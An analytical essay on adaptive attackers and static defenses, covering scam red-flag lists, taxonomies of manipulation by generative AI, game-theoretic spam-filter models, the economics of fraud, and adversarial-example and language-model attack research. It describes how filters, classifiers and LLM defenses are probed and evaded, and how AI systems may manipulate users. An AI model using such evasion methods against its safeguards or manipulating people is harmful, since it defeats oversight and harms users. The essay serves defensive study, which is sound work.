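# Adaptive attackers and defenses built on known manipulation tactics

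## What known-tactic defenses are and why an adaptive attacker is a problem for them

A known-tactic defense protects against manipulation by recognizing tactics that someone has already described. Its most familiar form is the red-flag list, a short public list of warning signs. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, publishes one titled "Four Signs That It's a Scam". The signs are that a caller or writer pretends to be from an organization the target knows, announces a problem or a prize, presses for immediate action, and tells the target to pay in a specific way, such as by cryptocurrency, wire transfer, payment app or gift card.

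The list helps only if the target remembers the signs, notices that a message matches one of them, and breaks off before paying. The FTC then advises contacting the organization through a website or telephone number found independently, and telling a friend or relative before doing anything else. Straight Arrow's *Can law enforcement catch up to AI scams?*, a news article on AI-assisted fraud, describes a case that followed this course. A supposed tax investigator told an American woman that she was about to be arrested. The official identity, the problem and the threat match three of the four signs. She called her son-in-law, Mike Centrella, a former Secret Service official, who asked whether she had paid her taxes. She had, which was enough to identify the scam.

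The FTC page mixes two kinds of advice. Some of it, such as how to spot pressure or a false identity, depends on knowing what scammers have done before. The advice to hang up and call the bank on the number printed on the card works equally well against a story nobody has heard yet. It is a tactic-independent control, meaning a rule that is tied to the requested action and applies whatever the caller said. A company that requires a second employee to approve every large transfer also has one. The sign about payment methods falls between the two kinds. It concerns the request, but it lists methods scammers have already used, so it doesn't cover a scammer who asks for a different one.

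### Where the lists come from

Victims supply much of the information these defenses are built on, which is why the FTC page closes by asking them to report. But their reports have large gaps. The Consumer Fraud Research Group's *Investor Fraud Study* (2006) surveyed 165 victims of investment and lottery fraud, each with a verified loss of at least $1,000. Only 20 to 60 percent acknowledged that they were victims, depending on how the interviewer asked.

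The same team had a more direct source in recordings of fraudsters' pitches. Law enforcement agencies had made them by taking over the phone lines of elderly people whom fraudsters were calling repeatedly and answering in their place. From 650 tapes, the researchers coded 128 full transcripts covering seven types of scam. They counted 1,103 uses of influence tactics, or 8.6 per pitch, and identified thirteen common tactics. The most common was offering the prospect of wealth (248 uses), followed by making the offer seem rare (168) and claiming to represent a known legitimate business (121). The least common of the thirteen was playing a helpless dependent (15). The team also drew on conversations with fraudsters, one of whom described putting victims in "a haze of ether" and selling to them before it wore off.

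Many of the names for these tactics come from the psychology of persuasion. As a participant observer, the social psychologist Robert Cialdini studied the techniques that marketers, fundraisers and salespeople learn and use, and he arrived at six principles. People tend to comply when they owe a favor (reciprocity), when they have already committed themselves (consistency), when others are doing the same (social validation), when they like the person asking (liking), when the request comes from an authority, and when the thing on offer is scarce. Most of the people he studied made their living legally, and honest sellers use these tactics constantly, so a defense that relies on the list will flag honest sellers too. The Consumer Fraud Research Group found nearly all the major tactics from the police tapes in ordinary home-shopping broadcasts, including the countdown clock.

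In *Understanding Scam Victims* (2011), Frank Stajano, a computer-security researcher at Cambridge, and Paul Wilson, a conjuror and expert on cheating, drew seven principles from fraud. Wilson had helped re-create hundreds of scams on unsuspecting people for the BBC series *The Real Hustle*. The principles are distraction, social compliance (the habit of obeying authority), herd (others seem to share the risk), dishonesty, kindness, need and greed, and time pressure. Stajano and Wilson concede that their material came from a television show, not a controlled experiment. The dishonesty principle helps explain the gaps in victim reports, because a target drawn in by his own wrongdoing then avoids the police.

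Accounts like Stajano and Wilson's also record scam scripts. A scam script is the usual sequence of steps in one type of fraud, from first contact to payment. In their account of the "419" or Nigerian scam, a supposed official asks for help moving millions of dollars abroad and offers a share. Once the target accepts, the official asks for an advance to cover expenses. New expenses keep arising, each with a promise that the money is about to move. Anyone who knows the script can recognize the scam early, but knowing it helps little against a different fraud.

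For this reason some educators prefer to teach tactics. FINRA's *Fighting Fraud* (2023), a brochure from the self-regulatory body of US brokerage firms, says that understanding the tactics that recur across schemes matters more than knowing the exact scam. FINRA's *Avoid Fraud*, a web page for investors, names five: phantom riches, source credibility, social consensus, reciprocity and scarcity. The 2006 survey gave this approach some support. Victims of investment fraud answered 57.75 percent of eight financial-literacy questions correctly, against 41 percent for non-victims, so ignorance of finance did not explain the victims' losses. The researchers thought the most plausible explanation was that financial knowledge does not protect people against persuasion tactics, and they recommended teaching the tactics. But the victims also had more education and higher incomes than the non-victims,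 so the gap may partly reflect whom fraudsters target. The survey also did not test whether teaching the tactics protects anyone, which would take an experiment.

### From scam lists to taxonomies for AI

A tactic taxonomy sorts manipulation into named tactics for teaching, labeling or automatic detection. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) contains one for AI systems that produce text. The taxonomy has six mechanisms: trust and rapport, anthropomorphism, personalization, deception and lack of transparency, manipulative strategies, and alteration of the choice environment. These cover 37 contributing features, including flattery, false authority, gaslighting, threats and anchoring.

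The team, most of it at Google DeepMind, reviewed the literature, held workshops with academics from fields such as philosophy, linguistics, neuroscience and economics, and kept only mechanisms with clear links to persuasion in existing research. That filter excludes speculation along with any tactic that nobody has yet studied, and the team calls the set "not comprehensive". The entries on rapport lean on Cialdini's work on human persuasion, while others, such as a machine's use of "I" and "me", come from research on how people respond to robots and chatbots.

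Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, turned part of this taxonomy into a measuring instrument. A manipulative cue is a passage in a message that matches a tactic in a taxonomy, and they chose eight: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning of outsiders, doubt about one's environment, doubt about one's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. A second language model then read the replies of the model under test, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and marked the cues in them. (Whether such cues predict a change of mind is a separate question, which the same experiments address.)

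The table below matches entries from five of these lists by meaning.

| What the tactic works on | Cialdini | Consumer Fraud Research Group | Stajano and Wilson | FINRA | Akbulut and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deference to authority | authority | authority, source credibility | social compliance | source credibility | none |
| What other people do | social validation | social consensus | herd | social consensus | pressure to conform |
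| Limited time or supply | scarcity | scarcity | time | scarcity | false urgency or scarcity |
| Favors and the wish to help | reciprocity | reciprocity, dependent | kindness | reciprocity | none |
| Earlier commitments | consistency | commitment | none | none | none |
| Hope of gain | none | phantom fixation | need and greed | phantom riches | false promises |
| Fear or guilt | none | fear | none | none | appeals to fear, appeals to guilt |
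| The target's own wrongdoing | none | none | dishonesty | none | none |
| Trust in one's own perception | none | none | none | none | doubt about perception |

The overlap in the upper rows is some evidence that human weaknesses are few and stable, since the compilers drew on material as different as sales training, police tapes and hidden-camera television. But later compilers had read Cialdini, which weakens this evidence. The lower rows show that each list lacks mechanisms another compiler thought important.

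None of the lists includes good arguments. El-Sayed and colleagues define rational persuasion as influence through relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, and manipulation as influence that exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. They admit that the two are hard to separate in practice, since a fitness coach may cite proven health benefits and also shame the client's body. Rational persuasion can also cause harm when someone reasons well from incomplete facts, as when a person gives a child a nutritious meal without knowing about an allergy. A speaker with a harmful aim who argues from true, well-chosen facts may therefore produce no manipulative cue, and a known-tactic defense with a perfect cue detector would still let the message through. The El-Sayed taxonomy includes cherry-picking, the selective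 sharing of information, but the eight cues do not, and detecting it requires knowing which facts the speaker left out.

### Static defenses, adaptive attackers and levels of novelty

A static defense stays the same while the attacker tries again, as a printed leaflet does until the next edition or an automatic detector does until someone retrains it. An adaptive attacker learns from the defense, or from failed attempts, and changes approach. Fraudsters did something close to this long before AI. On the police tapes, they questioned their targets at length and used the answers in later calls. One told the Consumer Fraud Research Group that he spent the first fifteen minutes of each call praying with a victim he knew was deeply religious.

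AI shortens the cycle of trying and adjusting. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that a conversational system can adjust its strategy in real time to what the user writes, and that no human reviews the vast quantity of such conversations. Kathy Stokes, who directs fraud-prevention programs at AARP, an organization for older Americans, told Straight Arrow that criminals are "using bots instead of humans to do the outreach". If so, they lose very little when an attempt fails.

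A changed approach can be new in its wording, its pretext or channel, or the psychological mechanism it uses. A list of known tactics works better against some of these three levels of novelty than others.

Wording is the shallowest level. Spelling and grammar mistakes used to give scam messages away. Experts told Straight Arrow that AI now writes the messages without those mistakes, but that the strategy behind them hasn't changed. People who relied on bad spelling have lost a warning sign, but the FTC's four signs still apply.

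Attackers can change the pretext and keep the tactic. FINRA's examples of the phantom-riches tactic have moved from gas wells with a guaranteed monthly income to a crypto token promised to triple the investor's money. Attackers can also change the channel. ConsumerAffairs, a consumer-news site, describes a version of the family-emergency scam that uses a cloned voice. The target hears what sounds like a grandchild, who reports a car accident, needs money at once and asks the target to keep it secret. Recognizing the voice no longer protects the target. The urgency and the unusual payment method are still on the list of warning signs, but the list helps only if a frightened grandparent remembers it.

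Examples of new mechanisms are harder to give, because a mechanism can be new to a list without being new to the world. One that is missing from an older list appears in Stajano and Wilson's ring-reward scam. A woman who seems rich telephones a pub, says she has lost a $3,500 diamond ring there, and promises $200 to whoever found it. The barman tells the finder, her accomplice, that the reward is only $20, haggles, and pays him $50 out of his own pocket for a ring that cost $5. The scam exploits the barman's own dishonesty, which is not on the list for a defender trained on Cialdini's six principles. That defender might still notice the hurry, which resembles scarcity, so the list partly matches even this scam. For mechanisms that are new to the world, El-Sayed and colleagues expect that known ones may combine or "develop into novel ones", but their example, images combined with an emotional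 appeal, consists of familiar parts.

### Three claims about these defenses

The novelty claim is that lists compiled from human manipulators miss approaches that an AI system may find. El-Sayed and colleagues don't quite make this claim, but they give reasons for it: an exhaustive list is infeasible, and live exchange with a user allows "more targeted and nuanced forms of manipulation". Stajano and Wilson are the most likely to disagree, since they hold that hustlers have been exploiting the same small set of behavioral patterns "forever". FINRA agrees with them, at least about investment fraud, where it finds that contact methods have evolved while many persuasion techniques "remain consistent". Specifying what counts as new resolves much of this disagreement. New wordings and channels could keep appearing without contradicting Stajano and Wilson's argument, which only a new mechanism would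 count against.

The retry claim is that a fixed defense loses to an attacker who can keep trying, even one who only reuses known tactics. If each attempt has a 2 percent chance of getting past the defense and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of fifty attempts succeeds is about 64 percent. El-Sayed and colleagues come close to this claim when they call AI safety classifiers that work from a description or a handful of examples "a feeble defence against an antagonist motivated to generate manipulative outputs", though they report better performance from classifiers trained on more examples. It is less clear whether the claim applies to people, because someone who receives fifty suspicious calls may grow warier with each or may tire, and in either case the attempts are not independent.

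The learning claim, that defenders also learn from every attack they observe, counters both of these. Centrella gave Straight Arrow a bare version of it, saying that criminals might have the advantage over law enforcement now, "but that's going to change over time". El-Sayed and colleagues describe how defenders could learn, by monitoring deployed systems, opening reporting channels for users, and training detectors on transcripts of highly persuasive conversations. But having to observe the attacks is a serious limitation, because many verified victims in the 2006 survey did not acknowledge any fraud.

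The FTC has revised its own list over the years, presumably in response to what scammers did. The undated edition of its leaflet *How to Avoid a Scam*, probably the oldest of three, warns against paying by gift card or money transfer and against sending back money from a deposited check. The 2022 edition also names cryptocurrency, and the 2023 edition adds payment apps. The leaflets don't date the first fraud by each method, so they can't be used to measure the update lag, which is the time from the first use of a new approach to when the defense recognizes it.

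## What formal models say about fixed and learning defenses

The retry and learning claims both have mathematical versions, and some of the clearest come from research on spam filters. A spam filter is a simple known-tactic defense. It learns from old messages which words are typical of spam and blocks new messages that contain enough of them. Because the rule is explicit, researchers can calculate what an adaptive attacker should do against it and how the defender should respond. People are harder to model, so the results apply to them only to the extent that the assumptions do.

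### Spam filtering as a game

In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) described spam filtering as a game between two players. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the source of the messages does not respond to the filter. Some methods allow the source to change over time, but Dalvi and colleagues point out that these don't solve the problem, because the changes depend on the filter.

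The defender gains from every message the filter labels correctly and loses from every mistake, with a far greater loss from blocking a legitimate message than from letting a piece of spam through. The attacker gains whenever a piece of spam passes but loses something with every change made to it, so a change is worth making only if the loss is smaller than the gain from getting through. A spammer, for example, won't rewrite an advertisement so heavily that it no longer sells the product.

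The filter in the model is a naive Bayes classifier, which was then the standard type. It scores each word by how much more often the word appears in spam than in innocent mail, adds up the scores, and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. If a message is 6 points over the threshold, the spammer can get it through by adding three innocent words that score −2 each. In general, the attacker's best reply to a fixed filter is the set of changes that brings the total down to the threshold with the least effort. If even that set takes more effort than success is worth, the attacker leaves the message unchanged.

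The defender's best reply is a new filter that calculates which original spam messages the attacker would have turned into the one that arrived, and adds up how common those originals are. The filter blocks an innocent-looking message if it is the easiest disguise for a lot of common spam.

Dalvi and colleagues tested the attack and the new filter on mail from a linguistics discussion list, with 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages when they were unaltered and all 481 when the attacker could add up to 20 words to each. The new filter missed 93 of the same altered messages. A second version of the attack, which could only replace words with synonyms, got 408 messages past the ordinary filter and 164 past the new one.

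The attacker in these tests changed only the wording, the shallowest level of novelty, and kept the same product and sales pitch. The result therefore supports the view that a fixed defense loses to an attacker who adapts, but it doesn't show whether an attacker could find a psychological mechanism that no list describes.

The setup also helped both players, because each knew the other's costs and the attacker knew every word score. In the tests, the attacker faced no penalty when the filter caught a message, although the general model allows for one.

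### Finding a way through by trial and error

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) considered it unrealistic that an attacker would know the filter's scores, so they studied what an attacker could achieve by trial and error. Their attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, can submit any other message, and learns only whether it gets through. The attacker's goal is to find a passing message as close as possible to the ideal sales pitch. Lowd and Meek count a type of filter as vulnerable if the number of attempts this takes grows as some fixed power of the number of features, and as resistant if it grows exponentially, so that each added feature multiplies the number of attempts.

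The simplest vulnerable case in these models resembles a red-flag list. A rule raises an alarm if a message contains any one of several signs, and an attacker can think of fifty signs that might be on the list. The attacker tests each sign separately by adding it to a message that passes and seeing whether the rule blocks the result. Fifty attempts reveal the whole list. If the list is a published leaflet, the attacker can read it without any testing.

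Filters that add up word scores are harder to reconstruct. Lowd and Meek prove that deciding whether a particular word can ever affect the outcome is, in the worst case, computationally intractable. But their method lets an attacker evade the filter without reconstructing it. It starts with a message that passes and undoes its differences from the ideal pitch one at a time, keeping each reversal if the message still gets through. It then looks for pairs of differences that a single other change could replace. When no improvement remains, the message differs from the ideal in at most twice as many words as the best possible disguise does.

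To see how many attempts the attack takes in practice, Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages that recipients had labeled by hand. The median number of attempts ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and on how many words the attacker could choose from. In more than half of the successful runs, the disguise was within 17 percent of the minimum. The attack failed in 16 percent of runs against one filter and 28 percent against the other, because no exchange of words in the body of the message changed the filter's decision. Lowd and Meek chose the method because it was easy to analyze, and they say an attacker who knows the field could succeed with far fewer attempts.

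The attacker also needs to see the result of each attempt, for example through a test account at the same email provider. The website 150sec describes another method, in which spammers put a different invisible image in each variant of a message. When a recipient opened the message, the email program fetched the image from the spammer's server, which showed that this variant had reached an inbox. According to 150sec, such feedback cut the number of added words a spammer needed from hundreds to fewer than thirty. An email program that doesn't load images from strangers removes that signal.

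Nine thousand attempts are practical against a filter but impossible against one person, who would block the attacker long before the last one. An attacker can spread the attempts over thousands of people who have all read the same leaflet, but those people differ in memory, mood and bank balance, which makes their answers noisy. Lowd and Meek leave open whether the method still works with such answers.

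This method does not work against every filter. Lowd and Meek describe one that passes exactly two messages and blocks everything else. An attacker who has one of them and would prefer the other can find it only by luck or by an exponentially long search. Such a filter would make a mailbox useless, but some organizations protect payments this way, sending money only to accounts on an approved list.

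### Why the order of moves matters

In the tests by Dalvi and colleagues, whichever side moved last did well. The attacker who knew the old filter got everything through, and the defender who knew the attack then blocked most of it again.

The second result depends on the attacker not expecting the new filter. That filter is built on the assumption that a spammer will disguise a message whenever doing so is worthwhile. Its formula therefore gives undisguised spam a probability of zero when a disguise would have been worthwhile, and the filter lets the message through. A spammer who found this out could go back to sending the original advertisement.

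When Dalvi and colleagues continued the game for further rounds, the two sides never settled, and the filter's performance alternated between two values. The spammer padded messages with words typical of innocent mail. Retraining stopped the filter from treating those words as innocent, so the spammer switched to others. The first words then disappeared from spam, and the next retraining made them count as innocent again. A defender who replaces old warnings with new ones risks the same cycle. Keeping every old warning avoids the cycle, but the list keeps growing.

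Game theory can avoid the question of who moves last by looking for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side gains by changing its own alone. Dalvi and colleagues state that one always exists in a simplified game where each change to a message either carries a penalty of one unit or is impossible. But finding it requires the exact probability of every possible message, which neither side has. They leave the general case open.

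A defender who prints a list of red flags always moves first, because anyone can read the list, including the attackers it describes, before they act. Keeping the list secret would slow attackers down, but it would also keep the list from the public, and attackers can still discover a secret rule by trial and error.

A defender can instead interfere with the attacker's trial and error. In *The Adaptive Arms Race*, Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023) modeled attackers who see only an image classifier's decisions, and defenders who watch the sequence of attempts and reject or mislead anyone who seems to be probing. They conclude that such active defenses are necessary, but that attackers who adjust to them get past, so the defenses must adjust too. The police who took over elderly victims' phone lines to record fraudsters were doing something comparable, since a fraudster who wrongly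 thinks a pitch is working learns the wrong lesson from the call.

### Repeated attempts against a fixed list

How much retrying helps an attacker depends on each attempt's chance of success and on whether the attempts are independent. Suppose that each new approach has a 0.05 probability of passing a fixed list, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n attempts passes is then 1 − 0.95^n, which is about 51 percent after 14 attempts and 95 percent after 60. A better list that halves the probability to 0.025 only doubles the number of attempts needed for an even chance, from 14 to 28.

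The assumption that attempts are independent matters most. The figure of 0.05 could mean that every target has a small chance of falling for each approach, or that one target in twenty falls for every approach and the rest for none. In the second case, sixty attempts on the same person have the same 5 percent chance of success as one. Targets may also grow warier. If each failed attempt halves the next one's probability of success, the total chance stays below 10 percent however many attempts the attacker makes. Fatigue would make later attempts more likely to succeed.

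The calculation also leaves out any penalty for failing. A failed attempt may end the campaign, because the target reports it and a bank or telephone company closes the account. If each failure has a one in five chance of doing so, the attacker's overall probability of success drops from near certainty to about 21 percent. If the chance is one in two, the probability is under 10 percent. Reporting a scam call, rather than just hanging up, can therefore also protect the people the scammer would have tried next.

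Whether an attack is profitable also depends on the cost of each attempt. If each attempt has a 0.05 probability of success, the attacker needs twenty attempts on average per success. At $20 of labor per attempt, a success costs $400, so the attack is worth pursuing only if a success brings in more than that. If software makes each attempt for a few cents, nearly any success is profitable.

Finally, the attacker needs to know which approach worked so they can reuse it on everyone else who relies on the same list. A scammer finds out when a victim pays. Someone trying to change beliefs or votes gets much weaker feedback and may never find out whether a message had any effect.

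### A defender who learns

Now suppose the defender updates the list. The attacker searches for S days to find an approach that passes, uses it for L days (the update lag) until the defense recognizes it, and then starts searching again. The attacker therefore has a working approach L/(L + S) of the time.

If the defender's lag is 5 days and the attacker's search time is 20 days, the attacker has an opening 20 percent of the time. If AI cuts the search time to 2 days with the same lag, the share rises to 71 percent. Cutting the lag to half a day brings it back to 20 percent. The share depends only on the ratio of the two times, so a defender who learns can keep up with an attacker who gets ten times faster only by getting ten times faster too.

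The formula somewhat understates the risk, because a sensible attacker looks for the next approach while the current one still works. In that case, the share of time the attacker has a working approach becomes L/S, up to a maximum of 100 percent. The first case is then only slightly worse, at 25 percent, but with a lag of 5 days and a search time of 2 days the attacker always has a working approach. Having several independent attackers raises the risk further. If each of five has a working approach 20 percent of the time, at least one of them has one 67 percent of the time.

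The update lag consists of the time the defender takes to discover the new approach and the time it then takes to change the defense and distribute the change. Technology can greatly shorten the second part, but the first depends on somebody noticing the attack.

Suppose a new approach has ten victims a day, the defender acts after ten reports, and revising and distributing the warning takes four days. The table shows what happens as fewer victims report.

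| Share of victims who report | Days until ten reports | Update lag in days | Share of time open if S = 20 | Share of time open if S = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 5 | 20% | 71% |
| One in five | 5 | 9 | 31% | 82% |
| One in twenty | 20 | 24 | 55% | 92% |

In the bottom row, issuing the warning instantly would reduce the lag from 24 days to 20, and with S = 20 the opening would still exist half the time. Getting one victim in five to report would help far more. The low reporting rates in the table are plausible, since many verified victims in the Consumer Fraud Research Group's survey did not acknowledge any fraud.

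Targets who see through an attack can report it too, and they may outnumber the victims. Their reports shorten the lag more for clumsy approaches than for good ones. Approaches that persuade almost everyone, or that leave people content with what they did, produce the fewest reports from either group.

An adaptive attacker has a reason to look for approaches that take longer to notice, even if they work less often. An approach that deceives four people a day for thirty days has 120 victims, while one that deceives ten a day for five days has 50. If nobody ever notices the approach, a defender who can learn never updates against it and does no better than one who can't.

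Automatic systems face a version of the same problem. In the repeated game that Dalvi and colleagues ran, the filter learned each new set of word scores from the labels it had assigned in the previous round, so any spam that had got through counted as innocent mail in the next training.

The other way to shorten the lag is to anticipate the attack, as the second filter in *Adversarial Classification* did. It needed no examples of disguised spam because its designers knew which changes the attacker could make and what the attacker would lose by making each one, so it could calculate the disguises in advance. Such a list is feasible for word substitutions, but nobody has one for everything a manipulator might say. Dalvi and colleagues expect that filters facing resourceful opponents will always need regular human intervention.

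### What failure costs the attacker

The models discussed so far assume that the attacker has few expenses. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, argued that most attacks on people are expensive, and that attackers also have false positives, targets who take effort but yield nothing.

In his model, a fraction d of the population is viable, meaning that an attack on them would succeed. Each successful attack brings a net gain of G, and each failed attack loses C. Attacking everybody is profitable only if d is greater than C/(G + C). If 1 percent of people are viable, G has to be more than 99 times C.

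When attacking everyone is unprofitable, the attacker has to guess who is viable. Herley supposes an attacker who ranks a random viable person above a random non-viable one 90 percent of the time. If a success is worth nine times the cost of a failure and one person in ten is viable, the most profitable plan reaches about 82 percent of the viable people. If only one in a hundred is viable, it reaches 34 percent, because going after the rest would waste too much effort on non-viable people. A tenfold drop in the number of viable people therefore reduces the number of victims by a factor of 24.

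This is the best argument for static defenses in the formal literature. A leaflet that made nine out of ten vulnerable people immune would also protect some of the remaining tenth, because searching for them would become unprofitable. This would happen even if the leaflet covered no new tactics. The argument assumes that the attacker doesn't get better at identifying the people who are still vulnerable.

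The same reasoning explains the title of Herley's paper. On one website that catalogs scam emails, 51 percent of the emails name Nigeria as the source of the money, even though the country is widely associated with this kind of fraud. Sending the first email takes almost no effort, but the scammer has to correspond for weeks with anyone who replies. He deliberately opens with an absurd story that most readers will recognize as a scam. This discourages people who would have become suspicious later, so most of those who reply are worth the effort.

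Retrying also looks less attractive when successes are rare. Suppose one attack in a thousand succeeds, and each success pays a thousand times the cost of an attack. Herley calculates that after 1,000 attacks, a scammer has a 36.8 percent chance of having found no victims. At $20 per attack, a scammer in that position has lost $20,000 and can't tell whether the approach is bad or they were unlucky. Because each failure provides little information, the search time S in the earlier formula may be long.

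*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), by Florêncio and Herley, uses the same economics to explain why most people escape harm in any given year, even though most neglect some precaution and security experts often reason that a person is only as safe as their weakest one. It argues that someone who attacks millions of people has to make a profit on average. Knowing the name of a person's dog may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million dogs would cost far more than they are worth. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* adds that an attack requiring individual effort has to target people with more than the average to lose. Fewer than 2 percent of Americans have above-average wealth, so most people never encounter such attacks.

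All three arguments depend on the cost of an attempt. Herley sets aside the case of zero cost, where he notes that profit is guaranteed as long as any viable targets exist. Conversational AI moves fraud in that direction. Suppose a successful scam takes $2,000 from its victim. If the correspondence costs $20 in labor, attacking everyone is profitable when more than one target in a hundred is viable. If a chatbot conducts it for 20 cents, the threshold falls to one in ten thousand. Scammers would then also have less reason to put off skeptics with an absurd story, so the first message could become more plausible. However, a better chatbot doesn't remove the work of moving the money. Herley points out that criminals who steal bank credentials by the millions still have to recruit and manage people to empty the accounts.

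### The price of a longer list

Adding more signs to a list that misses too much catches some further attacks, but it also flags some innocent messages, which are much more common. Suppose that five of every thousand messages a person receives are scams, and that a broad list flags all five along with 10 percent of the rest. The list then produces about 105 alarms, of which about 100 are false. Someone who checks each alarm will soon stop. Herley remarks that frequent false alarms have already taught computer users to ignore security warnings.

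Lowd and Meek set their filters' thresholds so that ten percent of legitimate mail was misclassified as spam, although they think inconsistent labeling by the volunteers exaggerated that rate. Even at that rate, their simulated attackers usually got spam past the filters.

Dalvi and colleagues measured the trade-off by raising the penalty for blocking an innocent message from 10 to 1,000 times the penalty for missing spam. With no attacker present, the higher penalty reduced the number of innocent messages the ordinary filter blocked from two to one, but increased the number of spam messages it missed from 94 to 165. The trade-off is probably steeper for influence tactics, since honest sellers use them too.

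A defense that models the attacker can sometimes avoid the trade-off. In the word-adding tests, the new filter blocked no innocent messages. Its design assumed that spam would be disguised, so it no longer blocked innocent mail that resembled undisguised spam. But the same assumption would have let undisguised spam through, and the benefit lasts only as long as the attacker behaves as predicted.

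### When a static defense loses and when it can hold

A static defense loses when an attacker can make many attempts with little effort, can see which ones succeed, faces little penalty for failing, and has enough different approaches that they don't all fail for the same reason. An automatic detector that anyone with an account can probe fits this description closely. A person relying on a leaflet fits it less well, since people remember earlier attempts and can report them. A million people with the same leaflet are more exposed than one, because an attacker can try different approaches on some of them and then use whatever works on the rest.

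Differences between people's defenses reduce that exposure. In Herley's second example, the attacker's best plan reached 34 percent of viable targets. Herley calculates that if those targets fall into twenty groups that each require a different attack, the attacker can profitably reach about 2 percent of them, although nobody has become less vulnerable. Families who agree on their own code words and companies that have their own procedures for approving payments create this kind of variety without updating anything.

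A static defense can also hold if it checks something that the attacker can't profitably change. In the game of Dalvi and colleagues, if every disguise that would fool the filter would lose the spammer more than success would gain, the spammer sends the message unaltered and the filter catches it. Most red flags are features that are easy to change, such as the wording, the pretext or the name of the supposed caller. A thief who impersonates a supplier can vary all of these, but the money still has to reach an account that the thief controls. A tactic-independent control, such as calling the supplier on a known number before paying into a new account, checks whether the account belongs to the supplier, so it can stay the same for years. It offers no protection against someone who only wants to change what a person believes, because there is no payment to check.

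## Experiments on machine defenses

According to the formal models, a fixed defense should lose to an attacker who can retry easily and see the results. Computer scientists have tested this on image classifiers, language models and game-playing programs. Machines are easy to test because a researcher can attack the same program thousands of times, change one thing, and start again. This repeatability also makes the results harder to apply to people.

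### Testing against an attacker who knows the defense

The rule behind these tests comes from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) apply the same principle to machine learning in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They argue that anyone who proposes a defense should assume the attacker knows it completely, and look for the attack most likely to defeat it. They consider tests with attacks that aren't adapted to the defense "of very limited utility".

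The rule lets the defender keep secrets only if they are easy to replace and an attacker can't work them out by querying the system. A family's code word roughly meets both conditions, but a red-flag list meets neither, because anyone can read it and replacing it means reteaching everyone who learned it.

Ordinary testing measures how a system performs on average, which is a poor guide to how it performs against someone looking for its faults. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A million random tests have less than a 0.1 percent chance of revealing the fault, but an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random.

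### Image classifiers, 2017 to 2020

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into categories. An adversarial example is a picture altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the program puts it in the wrong category. By 2017 several teams thought they could detect such pictures. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers against three attackers. The first didn't know that a detector was in use, the second knew how the defenders had trained it but had no access to the trained detector, and the third knew everything about it.

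Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers believed, even against the unaware attacker. The fully informed attacker beat all ten. Five of the detectors gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images.

One of the detectors, trained on examples of altered handwritten digits, caught 98.5 percent of the unaware attacker's pictures. Carlini and Wagner then aimed the attack at the classifier and the detector together, and every attempt succeeded, with alterations only about 10 percent larger on average. The third attacker could fool the detector without access to it, by training a substitute on similar data and using pictures that fooled the substitute.

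The designers had mistaken statistical traces of particular attack methods for a basic property of adversarial examples. An attacker who knew about these traces could avoid leaving them, just as a scammer could avoid the bad spelling that gave away some scam emails.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were said to resist a fully informed attacker. Most attacks on classifiers calculate the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel slightly to push the classifier furthest toward a mistake. Seven of the nine defenses depended on making this calculation fail. The classifier still made the same mistakes, but attackers could no longer find them in the usual way. Athalye and colleagues approximated the missing gradients and defeated six of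 these seven defenses completely and the other partly.

The other two defenses trained the classifier on adversarial examples until it sorted them correctly. With the better defense, the classifier still got 47 percent of the attacked images right, and its designers' claims held. But this training gives only limited protection against kinds of alteration that it didn't include. Athalye and colleagues also point out that an attacker needs just one method that works, whereas a defender has to show that none does.

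Designers responded to the criticism by trying adaptive attacks on their own defenses. The share of new defenses tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defenses from leading conferences and got past every one. Many designers had reused an attack that beat an earlier defense without adapting it to their own. The successful attacks were simpler than the ones the designers had tried, and they needed no new techniques.

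Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen defenses to illustrate different ideas, so they weren't a random sample, and the researchers don't claim that the ideas are worthless. Still, the designers of twelve of the defenses acknowledged that the attacks worked. These designers were experts who had tried to break their own systems but had still overestimated them. No single attack would have beaten all thirteen, so Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adapting attacks couldn't be automated and that someone had to study each defense.

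### Language models and absurd strategies

Language models now do some of that work. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reported that adaptive attacks by people and programs got past twelve recent defenses for language models. The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defenses, although the original tests of most had found success rates near zero. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the ICML conference, tested AI attackers against defenders that kept no memory of earlier attempts. The attackers succeeded at most 1 percent of the time on the first attempt, but 8.3 to 19.0 percent of the time within fifteen attempts.

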